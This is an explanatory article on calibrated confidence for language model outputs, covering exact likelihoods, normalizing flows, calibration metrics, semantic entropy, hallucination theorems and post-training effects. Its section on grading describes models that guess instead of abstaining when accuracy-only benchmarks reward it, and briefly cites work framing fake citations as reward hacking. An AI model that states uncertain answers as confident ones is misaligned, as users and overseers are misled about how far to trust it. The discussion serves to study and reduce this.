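# Calibrated confidence for language model outputs from models with exact likelihoods

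## What exact likelihoods and calibrated confidence are

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a given text. It answers questions by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities, and some of its answers are wrong. Confidence estimation is the attempt to give each answer a number between 0 and 1 that people can read as the probability that the answer is correct. A pharmacist checking a dose could then act on an answer with confidence 0.99, but look up the dose if the confidence were 0.6.

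One way to get a confidence score is to start from the probability the model assigns to an output. For some kinds of model, anyone with access to the internals can compute this probability without sampling or approximation, and the result is called the exact likelihood. How closely it relates to correctness is a separate question, which is described in terms of calibration and discrimination.

### The likelihood of a string

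Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it, and the chain rule of probability turns those steps into a probability for the whole:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂)

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the answer consists of three tokens: "Can", "berra" and a marker that ends the answer. The model assigns them these invented probabilities: 0.6 to "Can" after the question, 0.9 to "berra" after "Can", and 0.8 to the end marker after "berra". The likelihood of the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of several hundred such factors soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Here the sum is −0.511 − 0.105 − 0.223 = −0.839,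 and e^−0.839 is again 0.432.

The result is exact because each factor is already a proper probability. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, an operation called the softmax. This sum is easy to compute because a vocabulary has perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Without the chain rule, a model that scored whole strings at once would need a total over every possible string. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes energy-based models, which have this problem. They give each possible output x an energy E(x) and set its probability to exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is a total over everything the model could produce. For most high-dimensional problems, Z can't be computed.

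An ordinary language model already has an exact likelihood over strings, with no need for a new architecture. However, the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and the usual calculation covers only one of them. The likelihood is also quick to compute. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) explains that generation has to go token by token, but when the text is already known, the token probabilities can often be evaluated in parallel.

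### The likelihood of a point in space

Text is discrete, but many confidence methods work with continuous quantities, such as the vector of activations inside a language model. The exact likelihood of a continuous quantity is a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume.

The simplest useful density is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. In one dimension a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the density

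N(x; μ, σ) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

and a mixture with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1, has the density w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂) + … Everything in the formula is known once someone has fitted the means, spreads and weights. Take two components with standard deviation 1, the first centered at 0 with weight 0.7 and the second at 4 with weight 0.3. At x = 1 the density is 0.7 × 0.2420 + 0.3 × 0.0044, or about 0.171. In many dimensions a covariance matrix takes the place of σ, and the squared distance in the exponent becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread.

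A normalizing flow can take on far more complicated shapes. It starts from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and pushes each base point z through an invertible function f to get a data point x = f(z). The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

p(x) = p_base(f⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|

Here f⁻¹(x) is the base point that x came from, and p_base is the known density at that point. J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f⁻¹ at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which a tiny volume around x shrinks or grows when f⁻¹ maps it back to the base space.

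The correction is needed because stretching a region spreads the same probability over a larger volume. In Chen's example, a variable is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so its density there is 1. Doubling every value spreads the variable over the interval from 0 to 2, so its density falls to 1/2, which is the derivative of the inverse map, y/2. In two dimensions, stretching one axis by 2 and the other by 3 multiplies areas by 6 and divides the density by 6. A flow also changes density by stretching, but the amount of stretching can vary from point to point.

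The determinant takes the most computation. A general D × D determinant takes on the order of D³ operations (Lu, 2026), so a vector of 4,096 numbers would need about 69 billion operations per evaluation. Designers avoid this by restricting what each layer can do. An affine coupling layer splits its input in two, leaves one half unchanged, and uses that half to compute a scale exp(s) and a shift t for each number in the other half. To invert the layer, subtract t and divide by exp(s). The log-determinant of the forward map is the sum of the s values, however complicated the neural network that computes them. When layers are stacked, their log-determinants add up.

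Invertibility requires the base space and the data space to have the same number of dimensions, or points would collapse onto one another and the volume factor would be undefined. The formula also assumes a continuous space. Ziegler and Rush (2019), in *Latent Normalizing Flows for Discrete Sequences*, note that the only invertible maps for a single discrete variable are permutations, so their language model applies the flow to a continuous hidden sequence and chooses the characters in a separate step.

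### Where exactness runs out

Some models have an exact formula for the likelihood but can compute its value only approximately. A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation in which a velocity field v moves each point smoothly between data and noise. The log-density of a data point is the base log-density at the noise end of its path plus the divergence of v accumulated along the way. The divergence, which measures local expansion, is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Jacobian of v. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses this method for the continuous part of a text model.

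The solver and the trace both introduce error. The solver does so because it moves in finite steps. *FFJORD* (2018), an early continuous flow, used solvers that adjust their step size to a chosen tolerance. Its density integrated to one, as a density must, only when the tolerance was low enough, and in training the error was no longer negligible at tolerances above 10⁻⁵. According to *FALCON* (2025), solvers with fixed steps are known to systematically overestimate likelihood for flow-matching models, a popular recent kind of continuous flow.

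Computing the trace exactly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so many implementations estimate it. The Hutchinson estimator draws a random vector ε and computes εᵀAε, whose average over many draws equals the trace of the matrix A. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) has trace 4. If the entries of ε are +1 or −1 at random, the estimate is 6 half the time and 2 the other half, so it is right on average but every draw is off by 2. Implementations usually keep one ε for a whole run of the solver, so if A stayed constant over one unit of time, the log-density would also be off by 2, and the density by a factor of about 7.4. This error hardly matters in an average over a large test set, but it matters for a confidence score, which has to hold for the one answer in front of the user. *Neural Networks with Cheap Differential Operators* (2019) cites earlier work in which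 the standard deviation for single examples was quite high, and adds that an unbiased estimate of a log-density has limited uses. Exponentiating it, for instance, gives a biased estimate of the density.

Other models give only a bound on the likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from a hidden variable z, so the likelihood of x is an integral over every z that could have produced it. For a neural network that integral is intractable, so training uses a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the bound falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions) from the model's approximate distribution of z given x to the true one. This divergence is also intractable, and it varies with x. Two outputs with true log-likelihoods of −10 and −11 could have shortfalls of 3 and 0.5, which gives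 bounds of −13 and −11.5 and reverses their order. Most diffusion models, which generate by removing noise step by step, also give only a bound, though one that runs as a differential equation is a continuous flow.

| Model family | What one can compute for a given output | Where error enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive models | Exact probability or density | Rounding only |
| Gaussian mixtures, layered normalizing flows | Exact density | Rounding only |
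| Continuous flows | Density from a numerical solution | Solver steps and trace estimate |
| VAEs, most diffusion models | Lower bound on the log-likelihood | A gap of unknown size |
| Energy-based models | Density up to an unknown constant | The missing constant Z |
| Generative adversarial networks | No density, only samples | Does not apply |

The literature classifies these models less consistently than the table does. *Machine Learning* (2025) groups VAEs with generative adversarial networks as models without a tractable likelihood, while *The Principles of Diffusion Models* and Lu count VAEs as "explicit" models because they have a bound on the likelihood. Confidence estimation depends on being able to trust the value a model gives for a particular output, and a bound with an unknown gap doesn't allow that.

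### A density is not a probability

A probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a standard normal variable has a density of 0.399 at zero. If we multiply the variable by 0.1, the change-of-variables formula divides the density by 0.1, so the density at zero rises to about 3.99. The chance that the new variable lies within 0.01 of zero is roughly 3.99 × 0.02, or 0.08. The chance that the old variable lay within 0.1 of zero is the same, 0.399 × 0.2, because both describe the same event.

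With 100 independent dimensions, the same rescaling multiplies the density by 10¹⁰⁰. A raw density therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which will matter when it is used to detect unfamiliar input. Turning it into a probability requires integrating it over a region, which takes work even with a flow. *Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Si, Bishop and Kuleshov, 2021) can compute the density of its multivariate model at any point, but it estimates the probability of an event, such as a value falling between two limits, by drawing samples and counting how often the event occurs.

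A language model's likelihood is at least a probability. The 0.432 above is the chance that the model, sampled without modification, writes exactly that string.

### Judging confidence on ten answers

Confidence is the estimated probability that an answer is correct. It is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so 80% of answers given confidence 0.8 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

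Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right, using only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.12. The system is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low.

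ECE depends on how the answers are grouped, even when the answers and their confidences stay the same. Merging the top two groups lowers the ECE to 0.08 because their errors partly cancel. Putting all ten answers in one group lowers it to zero because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6.

AUROC measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, six correct answers with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and four incorrect answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 make 24 pairs. Each correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than three incorrect answers and ties with one, which gives 3.5 points. Each correct answer at 0.6 scores higher than two and ties with one, which gives 2.5. The correct answer at 0.2 ties with two, which gives 1. The total is 3 × 3.5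 + 2 × 2.5 + 1 = 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5 / 24, or about 0.69. Guessing corresponds to 0.5, and a perfect AUROC is 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.69 but raises the ECE to 0.30. Papers can therefore report an AUROC for a raw log-likelihood or density, but ECE requires numbers that can be interpreted as probabilities.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and an incorrect one adds 0.81. Over the ten answers the squared differences add up to 2.24, so the score is 0.224, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a class that Si and colleagues describe as a standard tool in statistics for evaluating probabilistic forecasts. "Proper" means that a system gets the best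 expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is p and the system reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

If all ten answers instead receive a confidence of 0.6, the overall share of correct answers (the base rate), calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero, because exactly 60% of the answers given 0.6 are correct. But every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidences don't help a user identify the four wrong answers.

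| Scores for the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system's own confidence | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.224 |
| Every confidence halved | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.301 |
| The base rate, 0.6, for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The system's Brier score is slightly better than that of guessing the base rate, despite the system's worse calibration. Guessing the base rate scores 0.240, where lower is better. Sorting the answers into groups with different accuracies subtracts 0.032, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy within those groups adds 0.016, which gives 0.224. A good Brier score requires some sorting, but a method can have a low ECE without any, so a claim that a method is well calibrated means little unless an AUROC or a Brier score is reported with it.

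### Exact about what?

Being exact does not improve a likelihood's score on any of these measures. Models with exact likelihoods are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts them to make the training data as probable as possible. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that this amounts to minimizing the divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution. If pretraining, in which a language model learns only to predict text, went perfectly, the model's probability of "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital would be the share of such passages in the training data in which the writer put "Sydney".

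If the mistake of naming Sydney as Australia's capital is common enough, a model will assign "Sydney" a high probability. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe hallucination as, among other things, a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. The exact likelihood of "Sydney" describes the model accurately, even though the correct answer is Canberra.

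## Choosing what the confidence is a probability of

The likelihood of "Sydney" is the probability that the model writes that word, which users rarely want to know. Anyone who builds a confidence score must first decide which event the score is the probability of. The four common candidates are the probability of the string, the probability of its meaning, the probability that the answer is correct, and the familiarity of the input.

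Suppose a clinician asks a model which drug reverses heparin, a blood thinner. The right answer is protamine. Vitamin K reverses a different blood thinner, warfarin. Say the model can produce only four strings, with these invented probabilities:

| String | Probability | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vitamin K" | 0.30 | No |
| "Protamine" | 0.28 | Yes |
| "Protamine sulfate" | 0.25 | Yes |
| "Give protamine" | 0.17 | Yes |

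A program that picked the most likely string would give the clinician the wrong drug. Three other strings all name the correct drug, and their probabilities add up to 0.70, so the correct drug is the most likely meaning.

The 0.70 is the chance that a fresh sample from the model names protamine, not the probability that protamine is correct. Getting a probability of correctness requires collecting many questions on which the model gave its leading meaning a probability of about 0.70, and counting how often that meaning was right. If it was right 55% of the time, the confidence should be 0.55.

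Familiarity is how closely the question resembles the data used to fit the model or the confidence score. A model may make a common mistake on a very familiar question, such as one about Australia's capital, yet answer a less familiar one well, such as the heparin question with three spelling errors.

The clinician and an engineer looking up a load limit both need the probability that the answer is correct. String and meaning probabilities help estimate it. Familiarity matters because the estimate relies on past cases. If a score has been checked only on adult doses, there is no record of how well it works for newborns.

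### From strings to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write the probability of a meaning as a sum:

P(meaning k given question x) = the sum of p(z given x) over every string z that expresses k

Every term in this sum is an exact likelihood, but there are too many ways to say "protamine" to add them all up, so programs estimate the total by sampling. If seven of ten sampled answers name protamine, the estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. With a hundred samples, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Adding the exact likelihoods of the different protamine answers sampled also gives a lower bound, which is 0.53 once "Protamine" and "Protamine sulfate" have both appeared.

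The program also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A common test is mutual entailment, which two answers pass if, in the context of the question, anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other. "Protamine" and "Give protamine" pass this test. "Protamine, injected slowly" entails "Protamine" but not the reverse, so a strict test counts them as different. A second language model usually makes these judgments. Nakkiran and colleagues instead prompt a strong model to reduce each long answer to a short standard one, and then count the standard answers. They found with this method that base models are often well calibrated over meanings.

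Semantic entropy turns the groups into a single measure of spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one meaning. For the heparin question it is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. The entropy of the four strings is 1.37, and more than half of that comes from differences in wording that no clinician cares about. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues then presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations: sample several answers to one question, group them by mutual entailment, and treat a high entropy as a warning. The method suits confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answers that are arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated samples. It can't catch a mistake that the model repeats every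 time. A model that always wrote "Vitamin K" would have an entropy of zero.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, called semantic entropy the state of the art for uncertainty about meaning but pointed out two limits. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, not per answer, so a clinician who received "Vitamin K" and one who received "Protamine" would see the same 0.61. It also treats answers as either equivalent or different, with no degrees in between, so "5 mg" is as different from "5.1 mg" as it is from "500 mg".

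Later results are less favorable to semantic entropy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 estimators on four tasks and three models. The seven with the highest average AUROC included the likelihood of the string and the number of tokens in the answer, but not semantic entropy. The three models are small and old (two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B), and the average includes tasks with long answers, where grouping whole answers by meaning makes less sense. The result still counts against choosing semantic entropy by default, since it needs several samples and the string likelihood needs only one.

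### Why a model that fits its data states falsehoods

Assigning probabilities to meanings instead of strings removes the effect of wording, but it doesn't connect the model's probabilities to the truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model has to state falsehoods because it matches its training distribution, even if the training data contain no errors.

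Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. If a million documents each report one such lunch, and 200,000 of the lunches appear exactly once, then the Good–Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the chance that the next document will report a new lunch, is 20%. A model that matches the source must therefore report lunches that were not in the training data about 20% of the time. Nothing in the data distinguishes the real unseen lunches from invented ones, and the invented ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

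The simplest version of the theorem holds with probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. The term before it can be much larger. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes that term 0.82 and the bound useless. The theorem gives a useful bound when falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one.

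The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. "Calibration" here measures how well the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text, grouped by meaning, rather than how often answers are correct. Kalai and Vempala don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since they see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that recur in the data, such as the titles of published articles. They expect later training to reduce hallucination but leave the model somewhat less well calibrated.

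Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their proof uses the exact likelihood as a truth detector. Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements. The detector accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Its test set is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors chosen uniformly at random. Then

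generation error rate ≥ 2 × detector error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model puts on accepted statements and the total that the training distribution puts on them.

The reason lies in the detector's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the detector accepts many errors, the model must often generate them. If the detector rejects many valid statements, the training distribution puts a lot of probability below the threshold, and a model with a small δ must put about as much there. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid statements, and the rest falls on errors. Training tends to keep δ small, because when δ is large, just rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the training loss.

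The new theorem covers birthdays. With a hundred million training examples, 20% of which are birthdays that appear only once, and δ = 0, its bound is about 0.18. But the inequality doesn't make the likelihood a good confidence score, because the detector only has to reject random errors, while a user sees the errors the model is most likely to generate.

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that survive later training. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds L/(1 + L), so a penalty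 of 3 sets the threshold at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts replaced the penalty for wrong answers with an equivalent reward for abstaining. At reward levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored worse than a program that always abstains, because they answered questions on which their chance of being right was too low.

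Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested parts of this account in simulations and found that hallucination rises roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which is consistent with the miscalibration term in the bound. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that under similar assumptions, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also stress that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. It treats anything the source could have produced as a "fact", so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination.

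*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation from grading, arguing that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining and only computes the next token. This argument seems weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or a prompt can make it more likely. The four models in the 2026 test did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a better objection, noting that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them empirically.

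None of these results rules out calibrated confidence, because they limit how truthful a model's output can be, not how accurate a confidence score attached to it can be. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, giving each one 0.0027. That number is a well-calibrated confidence, since dates given it are right 0.27% of the time. But if the program samples one date and prints it without the number, the user sees a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

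### Picking the event for a given use

The choice of event also changes which score works best, so a score validated for one event may be a poor choice for another. Agnimo and colleagues studied four tasks, each with its own definition of failure: a claim that the supplied document doesn't support, a wrong short answer, a long answer with too few supported claims, and a failure to reject a question about something that doesn't exist. For the same model, the rankings of the scores barely agreed between tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation was higher between models on the same task, at 0.30 to 0.71.

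For a short factual answer, the natural choice is the probability that the meaning of the answer shown to the user matches the truth. The builder has to decide what counts as the truth, because a correct statement can be unfaithful to a supplied document. The builder also has to decide how to treat "I don't know", which Agnimo and colleagues excluded from their short-answer task. How high the confidence must be before the system answers depends on how harmful an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate by contrasting a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

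A long report needs a confidence for each claim. If a report makes 40 independent claims, each with a 0.98 chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 0.45, and a reader can't use that number to decide which claims to check. Readers can use confidences for single claims to do this, and can sum the error probabilities to get the expected number of errors, here 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, even if the claims are not independent. A correctness label for the whole text also depends on the text's length as well as its accuracy. In the document task, where one unsupported passage makes the whole response a failure, Llama 2 13B failed on 27% of its shortest fifth of responses and 85% of its longest fifth. For that model, token count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty estimators.

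For an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, the event should be an outcome. Two patches with different code can have the same effect, while payments of $100 and $900 differ by one character, so neither the string nor its similarity to other strings reliably indicates the outcome. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. That is easy to check, but an engineer may need a patch that fixes the fault and breaks nothing else, which is a different event with a lower probability. The definition should also say when someone will check the outcome, because a patch that works today can fail under next month's load. If the action is irreversible, the agent needs a higher confidence threshold for acting. When a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only if its confidence is above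 0.99.

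## Reading confidence from the language model's own likelihood

A language model computes the probability of each token as it writes an answer, so a confidence score built from those probabilities takes almost no extra computation. If the model's provider exposes the log-probabilities, a program can add them up over every token in the answer, including the end marker. It then exponentiates the sum, either directly or after dividing it by the number of tokens, a step called length normalization.

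If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the log-probabilities add up to 20 × −0.0513 = −1.026, and the joint probability is e^−1.026 = 0.36. This is the chance that the model, sampled again, would write exactly the same string. Length normalization gives e^−0.0513 = 0.95, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This mean describes how predictable a typical token was, but it isn't the probability of the answer or of its meaning. Many papers report the reciprocal of the mean, the perplexity, which is 1.05 here. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists both perplexity and the joint probability among the uncertainty measures that need only one output.

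The joint probability penalizes long answers because it falls at every token where another wording would also be reasonable. The geometric mean hides uncertainty about the one token that matters. For example, if the token that names the drug in a 20-token sentence about heparin has a probability of 0.3 and the other 19 each have 0.99, the joint probability is 0.25 but the geometric mean is 0.93. If the model writes only the drug name and an end marker, at 0.3 and 0.99, the joint probability is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.54. The doubt about the drug is the same in both answers, but the padded one has a much higher geometric mean.

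### The probability of the most likely string

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue against length normalization and give the joint probability a theoretical basis. They start from scoring rules, which grade a predicted distribution against an actual output. The expected grade on the model's own outputs measures the model's uncertainty. If the grade is the negative log-likelihood of the output, the expected grade is the entropy over all possible strings, which takes several samples to estimate. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead. It is 0 if the output is the model's most likely string and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is

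1 − p(most likely string)

For the four heparin strings, this is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

Finding the most likely string would mean searching every possible string. Greedy decoding approximates this search with little computation by taking the most probable token at each step. The proposed measure, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the resulting string. Greedy decoding can miss the true maximum. If "Protamine" is a single token, it begins two of the heparin strings and has a probability of 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.53 as the first token. Greedy decoding picks it and then stops, which gives a string with probability 0.28 and misses "Vitamin K" at 0.30, although protamine is the right drug in this case. Aichberger and colleagues also ran a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and strings of four tokens, small enough to check every string. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while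 entropy estimates from several samples still varied substantially.

They then compared G-NLL with five entropy measures, each based on ten sampled answers. The test covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion) on trivia, school mathematics and search questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best entropy measure, a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many answers share each meaning.

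The averages cover a wide range of results. On short answers graded by word overlap with a reference, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84. When a language model graded short answers instead, the range was 0.70 to 0.73, and on full sentences it was 0.56 to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Grading by word overlap may have inflated the highest result, because extra words lower both the overlap with the reference and the likelihood of the string. The likelihood could therefore predict the grade without predicting whether the answer is true.

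The same results don't settle whether to normalize by length. Normalization raised the average AUROC of plain entropy from 0.677 to 0.689 and that of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703. Aichberger and colleagues object on the narrower ground that they want to approximate the probability of one particular string, and dividing by length gives a different quantity. They trace one common form of the correction to machine translation, where its purpose was to remove a bias toward short outputs rather than to measure uncertainty.

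### Why training on log-loss favors calibration

AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration. The strongest reason to expect a model's probabilities to be calibrated is that pretraining minimizes log-loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why base models are often calibrated over meanings. They group strings with the same meaning into a class, call the probability of the most likely class the semantic confidence, and ask whether it matches how often that class is correct.

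Consider a model that is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 0.7. There is an easy repair. On those questions, multiply the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643, then rescale everything to add up to 1. The total for the top class falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The strings inside the class keep their relative probabilities, as do the strings outside it, so the loss changes only through the two totals:

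before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The repair improves calibration and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. More generally, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over classes if and only if no remapping of its top-class confidence would lower its loss. A version of the theorem for imperfect models implies that if no remapping could lower the loss by more than g, the ECE is at most √(g/2). If g is 0.005, for example, the ECE is at most 0.05.

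Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds all of these gains that are easy for the network to learn, but earlier theory only partly supports this. It helps that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because accuracy is still improving. This may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

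A language model also has to carry out any remapping one token at a time, starting before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment this requires. The model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 + (m − 1) × h

and then rescale. Here m is the multiplier for the top class, and h is the chance that the answer will end up in that class if this token comes next. In the heparin example m is 0.643. "Vitamin" has h = 0, so it stays at 0.30. "Protamine" and "Give" have h = 1, so their combined probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45. Rescaling gives 0.40 and 0.60, as intended.

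The adjustment is easy if the network can easily compute h, which means predicting the meaning of its own answer before writing it. The network doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained on other objectives or from models that reason first.

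The argument concerns only the most likely class, not the probabilities of all classes. It also requires test questions that resemble the training data and reference answers that match what people usually write. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The argument also does not justify using the likelihood of one string as a confidence. If every string forms its own class, an answer is "correct" only when it matches the reference text word for word. A joint probability of 0.36 could be well calibrated for a word-for-word match and still be far too low as the probability that the answer is true. The two events are the same in multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter.

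### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K, which is grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct, which is mostly competition level) and two factual sets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples that led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

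Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as single-word answers, as the theory predicts, since it depends on the meaning and not the wording. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model's probabilities can therefore be as trustworthy as a large one's even if it is wrong more often.

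The theory also led to a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to predict each model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. When the predictions were accurate, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The predictions were least accurate for models that reasoned before answering and for the smallest model when it wrote full sentences, and calibration errors were also high in these cases.

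These results support estimating confidence by counting samples rather than reading it from a single string. Using 50 samples requires generating 50 times as many answers as G-NLL.

### What post-training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions and earn rewards, and the probabilities that maximize reward differ from those that minimize log-loss. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right, answer B has a 30% chance, and a right answer earns 1 point. A model that writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. A model that always writes A earns 0.70. Reward training thus pushes the probability of A toward 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

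Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example conversations with log-loss, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because the third model differs from the second in being further trained on an objective other than log-loss.

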